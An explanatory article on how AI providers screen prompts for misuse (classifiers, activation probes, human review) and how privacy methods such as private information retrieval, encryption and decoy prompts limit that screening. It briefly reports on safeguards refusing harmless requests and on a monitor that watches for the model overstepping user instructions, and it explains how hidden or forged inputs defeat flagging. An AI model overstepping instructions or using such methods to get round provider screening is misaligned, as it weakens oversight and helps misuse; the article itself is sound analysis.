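# Misuse screening on prompts the provider cannot see: private information retrieval, decoy prompts and server-side safety filters

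## What screening does, and what it means for a provider not to see a prompt

Most people who use a large language model type a question, called a prompt, and send it to a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose servers compute an answer and send it back. The company that runs the model is the provider. Providers screen this traffic for misuse, both to keep their models from helping anyone build a weapon or break into a network and to find the people who ask for such help. Nearly all of this screening begins with software that reads the prompt.

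Researchers in cryptography and computer security have separately worked on ways to let a person use a hosted model without the provider learning what the person asked. Some methods encrypt the prompt, some mix it with fake prompts, and some process it inside hardware where the provider cannot read it. Screening has several parts and there are several kinds of hiding, so how compatible the two are depends on which part and which kind are involved.

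People mostly want to hide prompts for ordinary reasons. A prompt may contain a doctor's notes on a patient, a law firm's draft, or a formula that a company has not yet patented. Li, Gim and Zhong (2024), in *Confidential Prompting*, observe that many technology, health and finance companies restrict the use of cloud models at work, that privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR and the American health-records law HIPAA affect hosted models, and that prompts increasingly count as intellectual property. When Anthropic began to require business customers of its strongest models to let it keep their prompts for a time, Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, warned people in those professions to check the new terms before processing another sensitive document. Anthropic acknowledges that privacy or regulatory duties make it hard for some customers to leave data with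 the company.

Providers have their own reasons for wanting to see users' prompts. Anthropic adopted its retention rule on security grounds even though it expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In a February 2026 threat report, OpenAI described banning a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The person's activity on the account had revealed a large covert influence operation. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that monitoring each query affects users' privacy in a way that oversight of how companies train their models does not.

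### The path of one prompt

A graduate student might ask a model why a culture of a respiratory virus keeps failing, and so might someone who plans to cause harm. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a public safety report from September 2026, lists this kind of troubleshooting as an example of what the company restricts, with exceptions for vetted researchers.

The prompt arrives with an account attached. If the user came through another company's app, the account belongs to that company, which can add a "safety identifier" to show which of its users sent the request. The text then goes through a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. OpenAI's first classifier is fast and crude, and detects only whether the conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The virus question does, so the system passes the conversation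 to a slower model, the "safety reasoner", which determines where the answer falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

The main model is also trained to refuse certain requests. OpenAI trains these refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompt. For higher-risk uses, it adds more classifiers, which monitor the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer). If the activations suggest that harmful output is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to resume or block it.

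After the model answers, how long the provider keeps the exchange depends on the product and the contract. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the period is 30 days for its most capable models, with exceptions for some business customers. If an automated system has flagged the conversation, a trained reviewer may look at it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's reviewers consider the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, escalate the case or ban the user, and a ban can extend to the same person's other accounts.

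Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a softer option than refusal. When a classifier flags a possible attempt to write malware, for example, the system can steer the answer by adding instructions to the model's system prompt (the standing text that precedes the user's). Anthropic's later *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design that checks all traffic with a probe, a very small classifier that works on activations, and escalates only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The stronger classifier evaluates the question and answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies a similar two-level cascade for Google's models, in which a pair of thresholds determines how much traffic goes to the more compute-intensive check.

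Probes are popular because they require little extra computation. Anthropic's first generation of these classifiers added 23.7% to the computation, while the version built on probes adds about 1%. Probes add so little because they reuse activations, the numbers the model already computes from the prompt. If the prompt stays encrypted throughout the computation, the activations and the probe's verdict are encrypted too.

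### Five tasks

The pipeline does five jobs, and a scheme that hides prompts may break some of them and leave others alone.

1. Refusing means that a harmful request gets no useful answer. The provider need not learn that anything happened. A model that declines because of its training has refused, even if nobody ever looks at the exchange.
2. Flagging means sending the provider a signal that a request looked harmful. A flag can carry the full text with it or consist of a single bit.
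3. Attributing means tying a harmful request to the account or person who meant it. Anthropic advises developers who build on its models to store an ID with every call and to consider giving each user one, so that they can find whoever broke the rules.
4. Linking means connecting requests that look harmless one at a time. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios and other reporters the example of somebody who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect.
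5. Investigating and reporting mean that people examine a case and, where it is serious enough, tell someone outside. When OpenAI finds child sexual abuse material, by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known images or by running a classifier for new ones, it bans the account and reports the case to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. It also notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible threat to others.

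Refusal can work on its own. The other four depend on one another, since there is nothing to attribute without a flag and little to investigate without a record. Linking can fail even when the provider reads everything, so knowing whether the provider can read a prompt is not enough to determine which parts of screening still work. For example, OpenAI runs a second monitor on Astra, which watches for the model itself overstepping a user's instructions. Some requests reach that monitor without a lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI still checks each of them, but the system cannot link them into one history or automatically pause the conversation.

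### How often a flag is right

Three numbers describe how well flagging works. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful. It depends on what users send, so improving the classifier cannot change it.

Take a million requests and suppose that 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful requests and 999,900 harmless ones. Let the classifier be perfect in one respect and catch all 100. Let it also flag 0.1% of the harmless requests, which sounds like very few, but comes to about 1,000. The provider now has 1,100 flags, of which 100 are right, or about 9%. In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false-positive rate f,

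share of flags that are right = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f).

Keeping the base rate at 1 in 10,000 and the detection rate at 100%, the result depends heavily on f:

| False-positive rate | False flags per million requests | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 16.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

Two of these rows have counterparts in practice. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, and over a month of real traffic the newer system refused 0.05% of them, a figure that also appears in the research paper on the system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The detection rate matters much less for this particular sum. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) the misuse monitor caught 94.8% of the biology cases in a deliberately difficult test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.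 With the lower figure in place of 100%, and false positives at 0.1%, the share of correct flags slips only from 9.1% to about 7.5%. (Nineteen harmful requests in every hundred now get past, of course, which is a different sort of failure.)

OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. That is roughly 1 in 11,600, close to the example's base rate of 1 in 10,000. The forecast supports only the order of magnitude, because it counts the model's answers rather than requests and covers a single policy. The rate is presumably far lower for the most serious kinds of misuse. If one request in a million is harmful, a 0.1% false-positive rate means that only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

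Published false-positive rates also depend on the prompts used in testing. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons and tested it on hundreds of synthetic prompts. It detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, with 96.2% of its labels correct overall. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic. There were also too few harmless prompts to distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.1% from zero, since a classifier with that rate wrongly flags an average of one harmless prompt per thousand. When Anthropic ran the classifier on live conversations, events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, and it flagged some who were only discussing the news.

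Harder tests err in the other direction, overstating how often safeguards refuse harmless requests in ordinary traffic. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%, so the gain in refusals came with more harmless requests turned away. The implied 4.7% false-positive rate doesn't belong in the table above, because SecureBio tested biology safeguards on a purpose-built set and most ordinary traffic has nothing to do with biology. The Gemini researchers deal with this by measuring several false-positive rates, including one for near-misses and one for random long conversations.

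How many false positives a provider can tolerate depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic's Fable 5 passes suspicious questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that, according to Anthropic, this happens in under 5% of sessions. Users can tolerate that, but false positives are more serious if a flag leads to a ban. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests to a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

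This is why flags need a second look. Suppose a reviewer or a stronger classifier goes through the 1,100 flags from the worked example, keeps 95 of the 100 correct ones and throws out 99% of the rest. About 105 flags remain, and 90% of them are right. Most of the reliability comes from this second step, which requires the text. Anthropic cleared up its false nuclear flags this way, by summarising several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to recognise talk about the news. If a provider receives only the flag and can't see the conversation, just 9% of its flags are right. It can still refuse a request because of a flag, but it would be reckless to ban anyone on that basis.

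### Five senses of "cannot see"

A company's promise that it cannot see a customer's prompts can mean at least five things, which differ most in whom the customer still has to trust.

A provider not seeing prompts may mean that no employee reads them. By default, nobody at Anthropic can open the conversations it retains from its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access, for instance after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. The customer has to trust the provider on all of this, including the log. Software still processes every word, so all five screening tasks continue unchanged.

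A provider may be said not to see a prompt when it does not keep it. An insurer might sign a zero-data-retention contract, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed a request. The insurer has to trust the provider to do so. The provider's machines still hold the request in readable form while processing it, so classifiers can screen it. Deletion makes it harder to find out later what happened. OpenAI notes that, because of its zero-retention commitments, it cannot always explain in detail why its misalignment monitor stopped a conversation.

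A third possibility is that only attested software reads the prompt. A hospital might send patient records to a model that runs in sealed hardware, a processor mode that hides data from the machine's operator. It would first check an attestation, which is a signed statement from the hardware of exactly which program is running. Someone still has to judge whether that program should be allowed to read medical records. Users also have to trust the makers of the chips and of the software inside the sealed hardware, which for Li and colleagues includes the Linux kernel and Nvidia's graphics software. Li and colleagues point out that the services on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds protect prompts from the cloud company but still require users to trust the company that supplies the model.

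In the strictest sense, a provider does not see a prompt if none of its machines ever handles it unencrypted. A law firm would encrypt its question on its own laptop, the provider would compute on the encrypted data using homomorphic encryption, and only the firm could decrypt the answer. The firm would rely on the mathematics and on its own device and software to keep the question secret, and on nobody at the provider. This protection is stronger than that of sealed hardware, where the readable prompt does exist inside a chip in someone else's building. However, Li and colleagues consider that homomorphic encryption requires too much computation for real-world use with language models.

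In the last sense, the provider reads every prompt but cannot tell which one is real. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the message "Meet at 5 pm", sent along with copies that name other hours from 1 to 12. Similarly, a patient's software could ask about the patient's illness and eleven others. If all twelve questions look equally likely, the provider's best guess is right one time in twelve. The patient has to trust the developer of the software that generates the decoys, and the protection fails if the provider has other information that reveals the real question, such as last month's questions. The provider can screen all twelve prompts and refuse any of them, but it can no longer confidently attribute a harmful one to the user, because it may be a decoy.

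### The curious server and the dishonest client

Cryptographers state assumptions about trust by describing how each party might misbehave. An honest-but-curious server follows the agreed procedure correctly but tries to learn whatever it can from the data it handles. Li and colleagues model the provider this way. They assume that it would like to profit from users' secrets but is rational, so it does not tamper with the model's computation, because users could detect it. They admit that a malicious provider could do more, for example by altering the generation so that the model's answers leak the prompt. A guarantee against an honest-but-curious provider therefore does not cover a malicious one.

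A dishonest client is a user who does not follow the procedure, for example by running altered software, sending malformed messages or lying about what an encrypted prompt contains. The dishonest clients in *Confidential Prompting* want the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or other people's prompts. Screening, by contrast, has to deal with a client who wants a harmful answer, so it needs a test that the client can neither skip nor forge. Suppose that the user's own laptop ran the classifier and attached the label "harmless" to each encrypted prompt that passed. This would protect privacy, because the provider would learn nothing else about the prompt, but a malicious user could alter the software to attach the same label to every prompt.

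Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing deployed models, against adversaries that included users who attack the system and companies that misreport which model they are running. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but he found that they are ready only if the company deploying the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability.

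## Private information retrieval: fetching a record without revealing which one

Private information retrieval, or PIR, is a protocol for fetching one record from a database without the server learning which one. *Private Information Retrieval*, a paper by Chor, Goldreich and colleagues first presented in 1995, gives the example of an investor who checks a share price and does not want the database's operator to know which share. The protocol hides only the choice of record, since the server already holds all the records.

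### An exact definition

Treat the database as a string of n bits, x₁ to xₙ, and suppose the user wants the bit at position i. The user's software feeds i and some random numbers r into a query function Q and sends the result. The server computes an answer from the query and the database. A PIR scheme has to be correct, meaning that the user can always work out xᵢ from the answer. It also has to be private: for any two positions i and j, and any query q that the server might receive,

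Pr[Q(i, r) = q] = Pr[Q(j, r) = q].

A user who wants record i is exactly as likely to send a given query as a user who wants record j, so the query doesn't help the server guess which record the user wants. This property is generally called obliviousness, which means that the server's view (everything it receives and computes, including lengths and timing) has the same distribution whatever the real request is. If the probabilities are exactly equal, the privacy is unconditional, because no amount of computing power helps the server. A weaker, computational version requires only that no feasible computation can tell the distributions apart.

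More familiar protections still let the server read the request. Encryption in transit, which browsers use for most websites, keeps out eavesdroppers on the network, but the server decrypts the request when it arrives. An anonymity network such as Tor hides who sent the request, but not its contents, from the server. Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues, in *Private Web Search with Tiptoe*, point out that a search query can contain identifying details, and that similarities between queries can link them to one person. A server that deletes requests after use has still read them. With PIR, the server never holds the choice of record in readable form, though it does see that a client sent a query, when it was sent, and how many came before.

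### Downloading everything

The simplest PIR protocol is to download the whole database and look up the record locally. This is perfectly private and requires sending n bits for an n-bit database. Chor and colleagues proved that a single server cannot offer unconditional privacy with less communication.

Eight records of one bit each are enough to show how the proof works. They allow 2⁸ = 256 possible databases. Suppose that the user wants record 5 and that the protocol allows fewer than 256 different conversations, where a conversation is everything the two sides send each other. Then at least two databases can produce the same conversation. These databases differ in some record, say record 2. Privacy requires that the same conversation can also occur with either database when the user wants record 2, since otherwise the server could rule that record out. But the user would then compute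 the same bit for both databases, and for one of them that bit is wrong. The protocol therefore needs at least 256 conversations, and it takes eight bits to tell 256 things apart. The same argument works for any n.

### Two servers and eight records

Chor and colleagues got around this limit by placing identical copies of the database on two servers that do not communicate with each other. Suppose records 1 to 8 hold the bits 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the client wants record 5.

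The client tosses a coin for each record to decide whether to include it in a set, and gets {1, 4, 5, 7}. It sends this set to the first server. It then removes record 5 if it is in the set, or adds it if it is not, and sends the result, {1, 4, 7}, to the second server. Each server returns the exclusive-or of the bits in its set, which is 1 if the set contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The first server reads 0, 1, 1, 1 and returns 1. The second reads 0, 1, 1 and returns 0. The client takes the exclusive-or of the two answers and gets 1, the value of record 5, because records 1, 4 and 7 went into both answers and cancelled out.

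The first server learns nothing about which record the client wants because coin tosses unrelated to that choice made all 256 sets equally likely. The second server learns nothing from the absence of record 5, which would have been present half the time. The client could also have sent it {1, 4, 7} when it wanted record 2, after sending {1, 2, 4, 7} to the first server, or when it wanted record 4, after sending {1, 7}. For each of the eight records, exactly one first set leads to {1, 4, 7}, and that set had a probability of 1/256. If the servers compare their sets, however, they can identify the record the client wants because the sets differ only in record 5.

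For longer records, the servers repeat the calculation at every bit position, using the same sets. With one-bit records, the protocol takes more communication than downloading the whole database, since the client sends 16 bits and receives 2 when it could have downloaded all 8. Arranging a large database as a grid or cube saves communication because the client can describe its sets in fewer bits. With two servers and a database of 2³⁰ bits, Chor and colleagues' cube version takes roughly 12,300 bits of communication, or 1.5 kilobytes, compared with 128 megabytes to download everything.

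This privacy depends on the servers not colluding. Chor and colleagues thought that fear of exposure would deter operators, since one caught colluding would suffer like a bank caught in fraud. They advised users with more to lose than the servers not to rely on this deterrent. The argument also assumes that operators are free to refuse to collude. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs a private AI service in sealed hardware, passes its users' web searches to a separate search provider. It acknowledges that if the law compelled both companies to cooperate, someone could link users to searches by matching the timing of the companies' records. Tinfoil's arrangement isn't PIR, but it also assumes that operators can refuse, and fear of losing customers doesn't let them refuse a court order. Protocols with more servers can protect users even if a fixed number of the servers collude, but they require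 still more independent operators.

### One server and an encrypted choice

In *Replication is not needed*, Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky (1997) removed the need for a second server by accepting computational privacy, which in their scheme depends on a number theory problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Ostrovsky and Skeith's *A Survey of Single-Database PIR* shows that the same design works with many kinds of homomorphic encryption.

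To fetch record 5, the client writes down a selection vector, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, and encrypts each entry separately with a key that it keeps to itself. The encryption adds fresh randomness every time, so the server cannot tell the encrypted 1 from the encrypted 0s. The server multiplies each encrypted entry by the matching record and adds up the results. Writing E for encryption,

x₁·E(0) + x₂·E(0) + … + x₅·E(1) + … + x₈·E(0) = E(x₅).

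The server has computed the right answer in a form only the client can read. Eight encrypted entries take far more space than eight bits, so here too a real scheme arranges the records in a grid. The client encrypts a selection vector for the columns, the server returns one encrypted column, and the client picks out the row it wants. Communication then grows with the square root of the number of records.

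Seven of the eight products in that sum contribute nothing, but the server has to compute them anyway. If it could skip record 3, it would know that the client did not want record 3. Beimel, Ishai and Malkin (2004), in *Reducing the Servers' Computation in Private Information Retrieval*, proved the general rule: if the servers store nothing but the database, their expected total work per query is at least n. The two-server protocol meets this bound exactly, since each server reads half the records on average. (Even that saving has a risk. A server that reads only the records in its set finishes sooner when the set is small, and the delay could leak information about the set to the other server.)

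A server can avoid reading the whole database for each lookup if it prepares and stores extra data in advance. Lin, Mook and Wichs (2022), in *Doubly Efficient Private Information Retrieval and Fully Homomorphic RAM Computation*, showed how a single server could do this for any client. For about 8.4 million entries, the best such scheme before this year required 733 terabytes of storage. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Making Doubly-Efficient PIR Practical*, cut that to 171 gigabytes and answered a batch of 5,461 lookups in 112 seconds. That averages 21 milliseconds per lookup, but only when the server handles thousands of lookups together.

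### What it costs

For most schemes in use, then, the cost of a query is the cost of running the whole database through a processor. Henzinger, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *One Server for the Price of Two*, measured how fast various schemes do this and introduced a much faster one, SimplePIR. These are rough processor times for one query on a database of one gigabyte:

| Scheme | Time on one processor core |
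|---|---|
| The 1997 design with a later encryption method | about 2 hours |
| Spiral, the fastest single-server scheme before SimplePIR, on short records | 4 seconds |
| SimplePIR (2023) | 0.1 seconds |
| AltoPIR (2026), answering many clients together | 0.008 seconds |

The machines and record lengths differ, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable. SimplePIR is fast because most of its encrypted arithmetic depends only on the database and can be done before any query arrives. It processes about 10 gigabytes per second on each core, on a machine that can read 12.4 gigabytes per second from memory. The drawback is that each client must first download a 121-megabyte "hint", which changes whenever the database does, and then exchange 242 kilobytes with the server per query.

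Several newer schemes eliminate the hint. *InsPIRe* (Mahdavi, Patel and colleagues, 2025) needs no advance download and uses up to 50% less communication per query than YPIR, an earlier scheme that also needs no download. *ZipPIR* (Mahdavi, Diaa and Kerschbaum, 2026) processes 3 gigabytes per second without burdening the client's storage, although the server must store about 120 kilobytes per client for each query.

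*High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators* (Kim, 2026) describes AltoPIR, which gathers queries from many clients and reads each part of the database from memory once per batch. Every record still enters the calculation for every query, but matrix units built into recent Intel processors do that arithmetic quickly. With a one-gigabyte database and 16 cores, AltoPIR answers 2,013 queries a second, compared with 83 for the next best hint-free scheme that Kim tested. A client uploads 192 kilobytes and downloads 112. A graphics card was three to five times faster still, as long as the database fit in the card's memory.

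Searching is harder than fetching because the user doesn't know which record to ask for. Tiptoe, a prototype web search engine, covers 360 million pages. The user's device turns the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then encrypts the list. The servers compare this encrypted list with a similar list for every page. The device receives encrypted scores for one cluster of related pages, without revealing which cluster, and then uses PIR to fetch the addresses of the best matches. One search takes 2.7 seconds on 45 servers and requires 145 core-seconds of computation and 56.9 megabytes of traffic. Three-quarters of that traffic is sent before the user types anything. The results are mediocre. On a standard test, Tiptoe ranked the best page at position 7.7 on average, compared with 2.3 for a good search engine without privacy.

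Private search can be more efficient if its privacy guarantee is weaker. *Scalable Private Search with Wally* (2024), by researchers at Apple and Royal Holloway, reports 7 to 28 times Tiptoe's query rate on a database of 3.2 million entries. Wally's clients add a few fake queries and send all their queries through an anonymous network at random times. This gives differential privacy, which limits but does not eliminate what the server can learn about a query. The system is only this efficient when enough people use it at once.

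### Moderating the database

If the operator of a PIR database finds a record with instructions for making a nerve agent, the operator can delete it, and nobody can fetch it after that, however well they hide their queries. AltoPIR clients store nothing about the database, so they don't need to know about the change. Updating the server's prepared data takes about as much work for one record as for many, so Kim recommends making changes in groups. The server answers from the old data until the update is finished. Deletion doesn't help against anyone who has already fetched the record, which includes every client if the protocol had them download the whole database.

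The operator can also check the records before offering them, which invades no user's privacy. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pages would produce about 360,000 false flags on Tiptoe's 360 million pages, if nearly all of them are harmless. That is a lot to review, but the number does not grow with more searches, and the operator can read the full text of the flagged pages and finish the review before the first search.

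With plain PIR, the operator cannot let some users of a database retrieve a record while denying it to others. An operator with a record on virus cultures cannot make exceptions for vetted researchers, as OpenAI does. It must either offer the record to everyone who can query the database or remove it for all of them, unless extra cryptography enforces an access rule on the hidden query. One crude alternative is to put sensitive records in a separate database and admit only vetted users. Chor and colleagues discuss a similar division as a way to save computation, in which the user reveals which part of the database the record is in and uses PIR within that part. When sensitive records are kept separate, the operator learns that somebody consulted them, which is what some users wanted to hide.

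The operator also cannot tell who fetched a record or how many people did. A dangerous record that 10,000 people fetched last week looks the same in the logs as one that nobody has ever fetched. The operator therefore cannot prioritize records for review by demand, and it cannot identify and warn the people who received a record that turned out to be harmful. It can still close an account based on other evidence and limit how many queries an account sends.

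Even with a limit on queries, a user can obtain many records. In the grid version of single-server PIR, the client decrypts an entire column, so one query to a square grid of a billion records can yield more than 30,000 of them. PIR hides the user's choice from the operator but doesn't guarantee that the other records stay hidden from the user. A stricter protocol called oblivious transfer guarantees both, and Ostrovsky and Skeith describe how to convert any single-server PIR scheme into an oblivious transfer protocol. The operator could then limit each query to one record without learning which one.

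### Why a language model is different

A PIR server needs a list of records. Chor and colleagues compare PIR with an older problem, instance hiding, in which a user wants a powerful computer to evaluate a function without revealing the input. The computer could be treated as holding a list with one record for each possible input, containing the function's value, but they note that the number of records grows exponentially with the length of the input. This conflicts with PIR's assumption that the list has a manageable length.

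A provider could not use private information retrieval to serve a language model's answers, because it could not store an answer to every possible prompt, let alone run through them all for each query. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts that are exactly 20 tokens long. To hide prompts from its own machines, the provider would instead have to run the model's whole computation on encrypted data.

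PIR can still supply a model with text to use in its answers. Kim tested AltoPIR on 21 million Wikipedia passages, with a client privately fetching text for the model Llama 3.1 8B. When 64 questions arrived at once, the private retrieval took about a second. The operator of such a collection could vet every passage, but the model also draws on what it learned in training and can produce a dangerous answer that appears in none of them.

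The provider can train the model to refuse certain subjects. Like a deletion, this applies to everyone, but the provider can test the training only on a sample of prompts. The answers do not exist until somebody asks for them, so there is no finished list to check and clean. Blocking the exact prompt that led to a bad answer does not block the same question in slightly different words, which is a separate entry among the 10⁹⁴.

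## Why a server that learns nothing cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones

A provider that runs a language model has to judge each prompt as it arrives. An oblivious server cannot do this, even with a better classifier, because it learns nothing about the prompt.

### The argument

1. The server calculates a flag from its view, perhaps with some random numbers that are independent of the prompt.
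2. Under obliviousness, the view has the same distribution for every prompt. A request for help with a nerve agent is exactly as likely to produce a given view as a request for a soup recipe.
3. The flag therefore has the same distribution too, so the server flags every prompt with the same probability.

The detection rate d is the average of that probability over harmful prompts, and the false-positive rate f is its average over harmless ones, so the two rates are equal. When d = f, the formula for the share of flags that are right reduces to the base rate b, so a flagged request is no more likely to be harmful than one picked at random.

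Private information retrieval is the standard case. In the two-server protocol with eight records, suppose that record 5 is dangerous and the first server flags every set that contains it. A coin toss decides whether record 5 goes into each set, so the server flags about half of the users who want record 5 and about half of everybody else. If 100 requests in a million are for record 5, the server raises about 500,000 flags, of which about 50 are correct. That makes 1 in 10,000 flagged requests a request for record 5, the same proportion as among all requests.

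The argument holds everything except the prompt fixed, but a provider usually also knows something about the account. Suppose that 1% of traffic comes from accounts opened with stolen payment cards, and these accounts send half of all harmful requests. If the provider flags everything they send, it catches 50% of misuse with a false-positive rate of about 1%. If 1 in 10,000 requests overall is harmful, 1 in 200 flagged requests is harmful. But the provider could list these accounts without receiving any prompts, and it still can't tell which of their requests are harmful.

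### What a small leak allows

Many systems are not perfectly oblivious, so it helps to know how much screening a given leak permits. One measure is statistical distance. The statistical distance between two views is the largest difference that any test can show between them, where a test is a yes-or-no calculation on the view and the difference is in how often it returns yes. A flag is such a test. If no two prompts produce views more than s apart, then

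d − f ≤ s.

With s = 0.01 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the server catches at most 1.1% of misuse. The rule limits how much misuse the server catches, but not how sure it can be about a particular prompt. For example, a protocol that hides the prompt perfectly 99% of the time and sends it unencrypted the other 1% also has s = 0.01, but the server can read every prompt sent unencrypted.

A stricter measure limits what any single view can reveal. Toledo, Danezis and Goldberg (2016), in *Lower-Cost ϵ-Private Information Retrieval*, call a protocol ε-private if no view is more than e^ε times as likely with one request as with another. They accept some leakage in order to make retrieval cheaper. *Optimizing Leaky Private Information Retrieval Codes* (2025) uses the same measure, in which ε = 0 means complete privacy. Adding up the probabilities of all the views that trigger a flag gives

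d ≤ e^ε · f.

With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so a server with a 0.1% false-positive rate catches at most 0.27% of misuse. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, then at most about 2.7 in 10,000 flagged requests are. The provider would wait through nearly four million requests for one correct flag, and would collect about 3,700 wrong ones in the meantime. Larger values of ε permit more, again with 0.1% false positives and a base rate of 1 in 10,000:

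| ε | Most misuse the server can catch | Highest possible share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.027% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 15% | 1.5% |
| 6.9 | 99% | 9% |

OpenAI's misuse monitor caught 94.8% of the biology cases in its test set. To match that rate with 0.1% false positives, an ε-private server would need an ε of nearly 6.9. Some views would then have to be about 950 times as likely with one prompt as with another, and few people would consider the prompt hidden at that ratio.

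The limit still holds if the server flags more requests. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) gives a second inequality, which in this notation is f + e^ε(1 − d) ≥ 1. With ε = 1, a server that catches 90% of misuse must also flag at least 73% of harmless requests. The paper also combines the two measures in d ≤ e^ε · f + δ, where δ covers rare failures like the unencrypted prompt. Setting ε to zero turns this back into the rule for statistical distance.

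These are all upper limits. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies the same mathematics to the 2020 US census, notes that for some mechanisms with a given ε, even the best test falls short of the formula's limit.

### Servers with limited computing power

Encrypted prompts need a different version of the argument. A server with unlimited computing power could break most of the encryption these systems use, so the statistical distance between two encrypted prompts can be close to 1, the maximum. The encryption still protects the user because no feasible calculation can exploit the difference.

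Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, gives the standard definition. Two views are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient test D,

|Pr[D(first view) = 1] − Pr[D(second view) = 1]| ≤ μ(n).

Here n is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key, and μ(n) is negligible, meaning it eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n. Any flagging program that a provider could run in practice is an efficient test, so d − f is at most μ(n). The definition also lets D use stored information, so it covers a classifier that the provider has trained on known harmful prompts. A classifier that produced useful flags from encrypted prompts alone would break the encryption.

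*Semantic Security*, a set of university notes on the 1980s work that founded this approach, states that nobody can efficiently estimate any property of a message from its encrypted form. Whether a prompt is harmful is one such property. The notes make an exception for properties that hardly ever vary, because anyone can guess those. For example, if one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a server that labels every prompt harmless is right about the other 9,999 but misses the harmful one.

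A provider that keeps encrypted prompts could classify them years later if someone breaks the encryption. Later classification is impossible when what the server sees has exactly the same distribution for harmful and harmless prompts.

### Length and timing

Besides the encrypted text, a real server sees each message's length and timing, which may vary with the prompt. Lindell notes that some leakage of length is unavoidable, and the usual definition of secure encryption doesn't require hiding a message's length. A system that doesn't pad its messages to a standard length therefore hides a prompt only among others of equal length.

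McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, measured how much an eavesdropper can learn this way from ordinary chatbot traffic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each to a model 100 times, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded only the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets that carried the answers, and trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations. They repeated this for 28 models. They projected that, with one target conversation for every 10,000 others, a classifier could catch 20% of the targets with no false flags on 17 of the models, and half of the targets on eight.

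The projection is less certain than it sounds, because even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had set off a false flag, the true false-positive rate could still be around 1 in 4,000. At that rate, only about 7% of the flags from a classifier that catches 20% of the targets would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. The classifiers also recognised a topic, and asking whether money laundering is legal is harmless. To be useful for screening, a classifier would have to use packet sizes to distinguish that question from a request for help with laundering money.

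Still, the traffic does leak, so these services are not oblivious once the view includes lengths and timing. The formulas also work in reverse, so if a test catches half of the targets with almost no false flags, the views must be at least about 0.5 apart.

A provider that left such a leak open for screening would also leave it open to eavesdroppers. In *Whisper Leak*, the eavesdropper could be an internet company, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, and each would get the same signal as the provider. OpenAI and Microsoft responded to the findings by adding random padding to their answers. In one test, padding cut the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% is perfect. Sending tokens in groups or injecting fake packets helped about as much on a similar model.

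A server that runs a model entirely on encrypted data should leak less through timing, because it does the same arithmetic whatever the prompt. However, it cannot see when an answer is finished, so it must either generate to a fixed length or let the client tell it to stop. The stop signal reveals how long the answer was.

### Help from the client

If the client's software classifies the prompt and reports the result, what the server sees depends on the prompt, because it includes the report. An honest user's report would work as a flag, but a malicious user can forge one, so the server needs proof that the report is correct.

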